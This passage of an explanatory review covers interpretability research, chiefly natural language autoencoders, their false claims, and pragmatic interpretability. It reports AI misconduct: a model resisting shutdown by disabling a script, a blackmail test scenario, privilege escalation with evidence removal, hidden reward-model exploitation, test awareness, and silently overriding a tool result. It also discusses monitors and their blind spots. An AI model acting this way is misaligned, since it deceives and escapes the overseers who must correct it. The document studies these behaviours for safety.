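In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the question. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These strongly support the hypothesis, because anyone can check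 the data without trusting the NLA. Retraining without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the problem.

In a third case, the researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem and a code-running tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A trace of the features that influenced the output supported this, and it included features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while Claude read the question. The texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive, but the trace doesn't test that interpretation.

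Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, also tested whether NLAs help with a whole investigation. The test used a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier Anthropic study. It had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and it hid what it was doing. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The announcement reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data that had caused the behaviour, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

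That is a large relative improvement, although the agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer, since the text from an NLA for a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual habits but not reward models.

### Signs that Claude suspected a test

Companies test models in invented scenarios before release, and the results may be misleading if a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude declined. In some transcripts it never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text for one activation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

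Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Anthropic reports test awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It reports under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

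Nobody can observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked their measure of this belief by changing conditions that should affect it. The measure was higher on tests than in normal use. It rose when they steered Claude's activations towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic. The percentages are less informative than these changes because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens. In the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than Claude openly stated it.

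### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the texts contain many false claims about the passages Claude was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, quote accuracy figures for Opus 4.6. Claims about a passage's theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about people and other named things and 24% for claims about details.

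Smaller models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. It found that 76–93% of the NLAs' claims either contradicted the passages or had no support in them. One passage said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text correctly indicated that the passage was giving a real name, but offered three different ones, including "Kristopher Ellis".

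Given only these texts, another language model still answered multiple-choice questions about the passages with 79–86% accuracy and picked each passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A text can therefore be useful as a whole even if most of its sentences are wrong.

Training did not remove false claims in these studies, though it might be expected to, since false claims should not help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in all three open models for which they trained NLAs. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for one small model and found that the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

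### Does a good reconstruction show that a text is true?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a high reconstruction score does not show that a text is correct, because the text can identify an activation without correctly saying what it does. They imagine a text claiming that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and that it shows the model choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second claim or replacing it with a false one would hardly change the score, even though the second claim is the one that would interest a person investigating the model.

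Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns a similar idea into a proof. Suppose the verbalizer consistently swaps two words, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it does anything else:

```
original pair    h → "even numbers are rewarded"  → ĥ
altered pair     h → "even numbers are penalised" → ĥ
```

Both pairs produce the same ĥ for every activation, so they score the same on any measure of reconstruction, but a person who reads the altered text would believe the opposite of the truth. The proof therefore shows that any reason to take the words at face value must come from evidence other than the score. It does not show that real NLAs alter text this way, and the warm start and the penalty both discourage it.

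An experiment by Zhang and Turner shows how much the warm start matters. They trained one NLA normally and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA ended up with almost the same score and about a tenth as many true claims. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA only on the summaries' final paragraphs, which describe the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. In another experiment, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence completely within 100 steps.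 So training removes text that carries no information about the activation, but it can leave in false text that carries some.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the reconstruction depends on whether the claims in the text are true. Deleting a single true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the passage also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is expected if words improve the reconstruction by being close to the subject. All of the deleted claims were about the passage, so the experiment doesn't test claims such as the one about breaking bad news gently.

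The edits to the texts are better evidence. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with steering in a random direction. The edited words named no particular answer, so the edit did more than promote a word. However, Claude's behaviour here was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

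Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words matter, but point out that the evidence for this comes from an intervention, steering Claude and watching what it does, rather than from the reconstruction score. They also suggest that adding the difference may work much like telling Claude that even numbers bring a penalty, in which case the result would not show that Claude already held a belief about rewards.

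Their objection is strongest for awareness of being tested. The three checks show that something in Claude differs between tests and normal use, and that the NLA's texts reflect it, but not that it is a belief. A state that represents artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark could change in the same way. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own controls, their measure flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Claude had good reason to represent the idea of a test in those conversations without believing that it was being tested.

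### Gist without facts

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested which claims the reconstruction depends on. The study took 1,517 specific claims from the texts of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative while leaving the rest of the text alone, and ran the reconstructor again. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing a whole text did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend on the general subject and hardly at all on individual facts.

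The 2% is a lower limit because the test misses a lot. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. The other 98% of claims were not necessarily false, because the reconstructor can ignore a true claim. The figure may be low partly because the activations don't contain the specific facts. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed summaries may then invent the missing details.

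Lek and colleagues found another reason why true information can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The text "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't change and the verbalizer gets no reward. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with one that estimates the whole range of activations that fit a text. The new NLAs were about as informative as the old ones, and their false claims increased less during training, though the new objective doesn't require the text to be true either.

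Dingeto also looked for private codes, in which the reconstructor relies on false wording. In small artificial worlds where the right description was always known, such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto exposed them by switching to a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer. The new reconstructor mostly ignored the false wording but still used the true claims.

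Large NLAs show less sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the NLAs' texts, shuffled the paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï swapped reconstructors and found private conventions in an NLA for Gemma 3 12B, but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model by adding simple linear readouts during its training, which keep chosen facts easy to find in the activations. A separate probe can then check what the verbalizer writes. In Pythia-160M, such a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The verbalizer still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. Researchers must also choose the facts in advance, so the method would not help with a motive that nobody had thought of.

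### Does the text tell us more than the input does?

Even a true description of an activation may add nothing to what we could learn from the input. An activation contains a lot of information about the input, so a verbalizer could work out roughly what the target was reading and comment on it from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using verbalizers that came before NLAs. One of them, LIT, learns to answer questions about activations. On a set of factual questions from earlier studies, LIT scored 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also scored 64% when it read the input and the question without any activations.

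Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food, but did not teach them to the verbalizer. In the first version, the facts matched what one might guess from the names, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to 0% when the names and facts were both made up. They also paired a verbalizer that knew the invented facts with a target that did not. LIT still gave answers that matched those facts 27% of the time on average. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but none could have come from the target's knowledge.

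This matters for the auditing result because the verbalizer there began as a copy of the misaligned model. When it named the fictional Oxford study, the name could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Either source is fine for an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but the ambiguity makes the result weaker evidence that the secret was active in the model's computation at that moment.

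To rule out such explanations, researchers need information that a reader could not get from the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on inferring bloggers' ages, when books were written and essay writers' native languages. For almost all of 32 question phrasings, Qwen was more accurate when given the NLA's texts than when given the documents. The texts therefore contained information from Qwen's activations that was missing from its direct answers. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents, so someone with access to a stronger model would have needed the NLA less.

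Other tests use models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to 12 such models, and the word appeared in the texts at 14–27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran an NLA on the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version, and recovered the word for most models. A verbalizer might sometimes guess the word from the hints, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the word appeared most often at the token that opens the model's turn, before the model had given any hint. This is good evidence that NLAs can report information that is in the activation but not in the input.

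It is harder to learn what caused a model's behaviour from these translations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B usually misstated the range of a random-number function, but almost never did so after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Having an NLA didn't improve its predictions over the transcript alone, and neither did SAEs or activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. The NLA's texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that the first caused the second in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

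The information may be missing from the activations, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest, or the verbalizers may leave it out. Denamganaï's results suggest that the verbalizers left it out in at least one case. When a prompt contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLAs' texts never mentioned the hint.

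A model's own written reasoning has a similar weakness. Šekrst and Geld cite studies in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. In other studies, a hint changed the model's answer, but the model left the hint out of its reasoning. Training rewards written reasoning for leading to good answers and NLA texts for good reconstructions, and neither reward requires the text to describe causes accurately. However, a model reads its own reasoning as it continues, so the reasoning can help produce the answer. A separate model writes an NLA's text afterwards, and Denamganaï notes that this text never influences what the target model does.

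### Reading for themes

Anthropic says its researchers read NLA texts "for the themes they surface rather than for single claims". They check statements about the input against the transcript, and they try to corroborate a finding with another method before fully trusting it. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found were more likely to be true. But recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbalizer writes every text and can repeat the same mistake.

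Better training could make the texts more reliable. For the last 50 of 550 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude reward true claims and penalise false ones. The texts became substantially more accurate without becoming much vaguer, although using this method throughout training had made them vague. But Claude could check only claims about the passage and what might come next. Its instructions were to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so this training gives no direct reason to trust those claims more.

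Those are the claims that matter most in an audit. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the NLA's texts described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript shows that the model removed the evidence, but not why. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to corroborate such claims is hardest to follow when they concern hidden motives, because researchers have no independent record to check them against.

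They propose that researchers separate the part of a text that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until it passes a test. The reconstructor makes one such test easy. Researchers can change the claim about motive and rebuild the activation from both versions of the text. If the reconstruction does not change, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the claim. If it does change, they can predict how the difference should affect the model's behavior, then steer the model with that difference to check the prediction.

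## How faithful must an explanation be for the use made of it?

Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers find faulty training data, even though most of the specific claims in the texts they produce are false. The researchers could check the data themselves, so a wrong text would only have wasted the time they spent searching. Someone using the same text to decide whether a model is safe to release would need it to be far more reliable.

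Researchers also disagree about what explanations in general should do. Some want an explanation to describe what is really in the network, while others only want it to help people predict or change what the network does.

### True descriptions and useful ones

The best argument for true descriptions is that they should still hold in cases nobody has tested. Someone who knows only that an explanation has worked so far can't say when it will stop working.

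Researchers may be unable to tell which description is true, since even tiny networks allow many explanations that pass the same tests. They may also struggle to tell whether they are getting closer to the truth. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind faced this second problem. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately. A perfect copy would have been extremely useful, but they could not say what a somewhat smaller error would allow anyone to do.

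They argue for usefulness with a case from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to build a direction for awareness of being tested. When they steered the model away from it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nobody had a detailed account of how the model recognised tests, and directions from SAEs worked no better than this simple one.

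However, the 8% is informative only if the edit had the effect it is labelled with, so this practical result still depends on a claim about what is in the network. If the edit made the model treat the test as real, 8% estimates how the model would behave outside tests, but if it also weakened the model's caution, the figure is too high. Nanda and colleagues recognise this problem and report that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it misbehave more.

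Joshi and colleagues offer a way to determine how true an explanation must be for a given use. They compare a network to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Only a magnet shows which is which. Likewise, what researchers can discover about a network depends on what they do to it. For example, if they look for directions by comparing pairs of texts, and the topic changes whenever the sentiment does, they can recover one direction for the combination but can't separate sentiment from topic using these pairs.

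That direction may be good enough for sorting more texts of the same kind, but it will fail on a cheerful text about a topic that appeared only in gloomy texts in the original pairs. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. If those explanations all lead to the same decision, the decision doesn't depend on which one is true.

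Joshi and colleagues accept that their guarantees rest on assumptions about the data, and that those assumptions may fail once a model is in use. Méloux and colleagues would also attach a measure of uncertainty to every explanation, as statisticians do with estimates. They point to brain imaging, where research groups that analysed the same data to answer the same question got different results.

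### Finding a hidden fault

A tool whose explanations are usually wrong can still help an investigator if each one is quick to check. Suppose it suggests 20 possible causes of a fault, only one of which is right, and each takes an hour to check. The investigator will find the cause within 20 hours, which might be much faster than searching the training data without any suggestions. If checking each one meant retraining the model, the tool would be nearly useless.

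In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find a fault in this way. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting supposed flaws in reward models, the same objective that AI agents later looked for with natural language autoencoders. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

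The game shows that investigators can uncover a planted objective, but not which tool was responsible for their success. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two mattered more. It was also only one team. Auditing a real model would be harder, because the auditor couldn't assume, as the teams in the game could, that there was something to find.

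Investigators may not need to look inside the model. Nanda and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that asking for the next one would cause it to be shut down. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over all other instructions, the model always complied.

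A model's written reasoning can misrepresent what caused its answer, but here it only had to suggest an experiment. The experiment shows that the unclear instructions mattered. It is weaker evidence that the model had no wish to keep running, because a model with such a wish might also comply once clear instructions left it no excuse.

People investigating a real incident usually want to know why a model did something on one occasion. Joshi and colleagues class this as a counterfactual question, which asks what the model would have done with the same prompt if something inside it had been different. For example, if a model answered a harmful request, researchers might find a change to its activations that would have made it refuse. They would then know something about that one run, but they would need further evidence to say that the same change would stop other attacks.

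### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor has to classify each case as it arrives, often with no time for anyone to investigate further. Its rates of missed misbehaviour and false alarms matter most. A monitor could even rely on a direction that nobody can describe, if researchers had measured these rates under the conditions in which it will run.

The errors are hard to measure because serious misbehaviour is rare. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of cases, researchers would have to test it on about 300 independent cases and find that it catches every one (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Those cases must also resemble the ones that will arise when the monitor is in use. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might score perfectly on examples in which a model writes something like "I should lie now", but fail to detect a model that deceives people strategically.

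The DeepMind team found that classifiers using a few readable SAE features generally did not cope better with new kinds of input, although the team had expected them to. A monitor therefore still needs testing even if people can read its parts.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic runs some monitors in production that use tools for translating activations into text, but does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a monitor can miss many cases and still be useful if it catches some that other monitors miss.

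The need for such monitors is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which does this much better than earlier Claude models. Anyone who monitors only what such a model writes will see less of how it reached its answer.

### Learning about the world from a model

Scientists sometimes train a network to predict something in nature and then study the network to try to learn how nature works. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the network is not enough for this purpose.

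Suppose a network learns to predict where the planets will appear in the sky, and researchers show that it does this by adding up circular motions around the Earth. Ptolemy's astronomy worked much like this and gave useful predictions for more than a thousand years. The explanation could be entirely faithful to the network, and the network's predictions accurate, even though the planets do not move that way.

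We can test whether the network's outputs are right by comparing its predictions with the sky, and whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the network. Neither test compares the network's workings with those of the solar system. Galileo made that kind of comparison when he saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement of the solar system rules out.

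An explanation of a scientific model gives scientists hypotheses, which they have to test on the phenomenon itself. Someone who only wants to use the model to decide where to point a telescope next month doesn't need to run these tests.

### Showing that a model has no dangerous aim

Researchers can show that a model has a particular hidden aim with one well-supported finding. But they can't rule out dangerous aims with an explanation that omits parts of the model, however accurate the rest is, because those parts could contain one.

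Imagine a model that behaves well unless a prompt contains a certain password. Researchers might correctly describe 99% of its neurons and find nothing wrong, because the rule for the password is in the other 1%. Testing the model's behaviour would not reveal the rule either, unless someone happened to try the password. Knowing that most of the model had been searched would be useful, but it would not guarantee that the model always behaves well.

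In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda said he did not see a realistic way to understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" some people want from interpretability. Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda still thinks partial understanding has produced useful safety tools and will produce more.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

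Until recently, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up this aim in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with what they and others had achieved, and they list several obstacles:

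- Networks may store features in superposition, including across several layers.
- SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away.
- Other parts of a network can compensate for a part that researchers remove.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, so there is much more computation to explain.

They could also now study behaviour in recent models that matters for safety, such as recognising tests, and plant a hidden goal in a model to see whether a method finds it. The team now chooses a task whose result would show real progress towards a safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. It expects more complicated methods to prove useful on the same task. After judging SAEs this way, the team concluded that they are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, they usually do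 better by collecting examples of it.

Lindsey puts more weight on urgency. Models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring, and Claude and other systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why this happens and explain it to the public. Its team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at a higher level than individual components.

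Neither announcement proves that full understanding is impossible. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several and say it might succeed with more time. Many people were still pursuing it at the time. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30–60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability and 100–200 on reverse engineering.

Some critics think the change will prevent the most important discoveries. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argues that curiosity often drives major scientific advances, whose benefits are nearly impossible to foresee. Newton could not have justified his work on mechanics by predicting how people would use it, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever develops a deep theory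 of intelligence.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, which is that pragmatic researchers judge all methods by the same measure, although methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't. The essay predicts that the methods that score well will survive, whether or not they produce understanding. It says that natural language autoencoders, for example, fail by both standards, because their descriptions of a model's thoughts can be made up, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text.

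The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a task can itself test understanding. The auditing game did this, as does any experiment in which researchers use an explanation to predict how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. But researchers can succeed at such tasks by explaining particular behaviours, so they have little reason to describe the rest of the network, as they would need to do to give an assurance about the whole model.

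Cammarata questions whether the outlook was ever as bad as the pessimists thought. If he is right that most neurons are readable, researchers can study networks directly and run large-scale experiments with AI agents. Superposition and SAE errors would then no longer be major obstacles. The other two obstacles on DeepMind's list would remain, and researchers would still have to explain how the neurons combine.

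Other critics think the change came too late. One long-time sceptic, commenting on the same announcement, calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blames the field for deferring too much to a few admired researchers.

### Building a model to be interpretable

Researchers could also train a model to use human-readable concepts from the start, instead of looking for concepts after training. Nanda and colleagues saw some progress on such models in 2025, but no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the cost is smaller than people assume. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters.

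Madsen and colleagues built on the concept bottleneck model, which first identifies which concepts from a named list apply to an input and then calculates its answer from those concepts. No such list existed for the range of text that a language model processes, so they extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label text with those concepts. They used that model to annotate over a trillion tokens.

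Most of Steerling is a transformer much like those in other language models. Just before the output, a concept module writes the transformer's final activation as a sum. In simplified form:

```
h = c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + cₙkₙ + u + r

score of token y = c₁(k₁·w) + c₂(k₂·w) + … + cₙ(kₙ·w) + u·w + r·w

cᵢ: how active named concept i is     kᵢ: the direction of concept i
u: learned concepts without names     r: whatever is left over
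w: the output weights for token y
```

Each term in the second line is one concept's contribution to the score. For example, the token "coffee" might get 3 points from a concept for hot drinks, 1 from one for breakfast, 1.5 from the unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 6. The contributions add up exactly because the model calculates its output from this sum. With an SAE, an exact sum isn't guaranteed, because the model it describes was never trained to use its features. Someone who wants to change Steerling's output can turn a concept up or down at the point where the model uses it.

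Steerling also avoids a problem with a common test of explanations that cite words in the input. Researchers often delete words to see how the model's response changes, but a text with missing words may be unlike the model's training data, so the response can be misleading. Steerling was trained to write by filling in hidden tokens, so text with hidden words is normal input for it.

To measure the concept module's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained models of two types, with and without it, using amounts of compute that ranged over three orders of magnitude. The module made training slightly less efficient, but the loss in efficiency did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of their output. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2–16 times as much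 compute. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts because the models differ in other ways too, so the matched experiments are better evidence.

These results count against the claim that readable models must fall further behind as they grow, but they don't yet show what would happen in a model as large as the best current ones. The module contains only 4% of Steerling's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect its share to fall below 1% in the largest models. These shares don't include the work of labelling the training text.

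The exact sum shows how much each concept contributed to a token's score, but not how the transformer computed which concepts to activate. If Steerling gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the sum might show a large contribution from a concept for state capitals. It would not show whether the model had first identified the state as Texas, because that step would have happened in the layers before the module.

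The names of the concepts also need testing. A concept that the model learned from texts labelled "hot drinks" could also respond to something that often accompanies hot drinks, and the contributions would still add up exactly. The unnamed concepts and the remainder have no descriptions, so an auditor who wanted to rule out a dangerous aim would have to examine both, and then the transformer that supplies their input.
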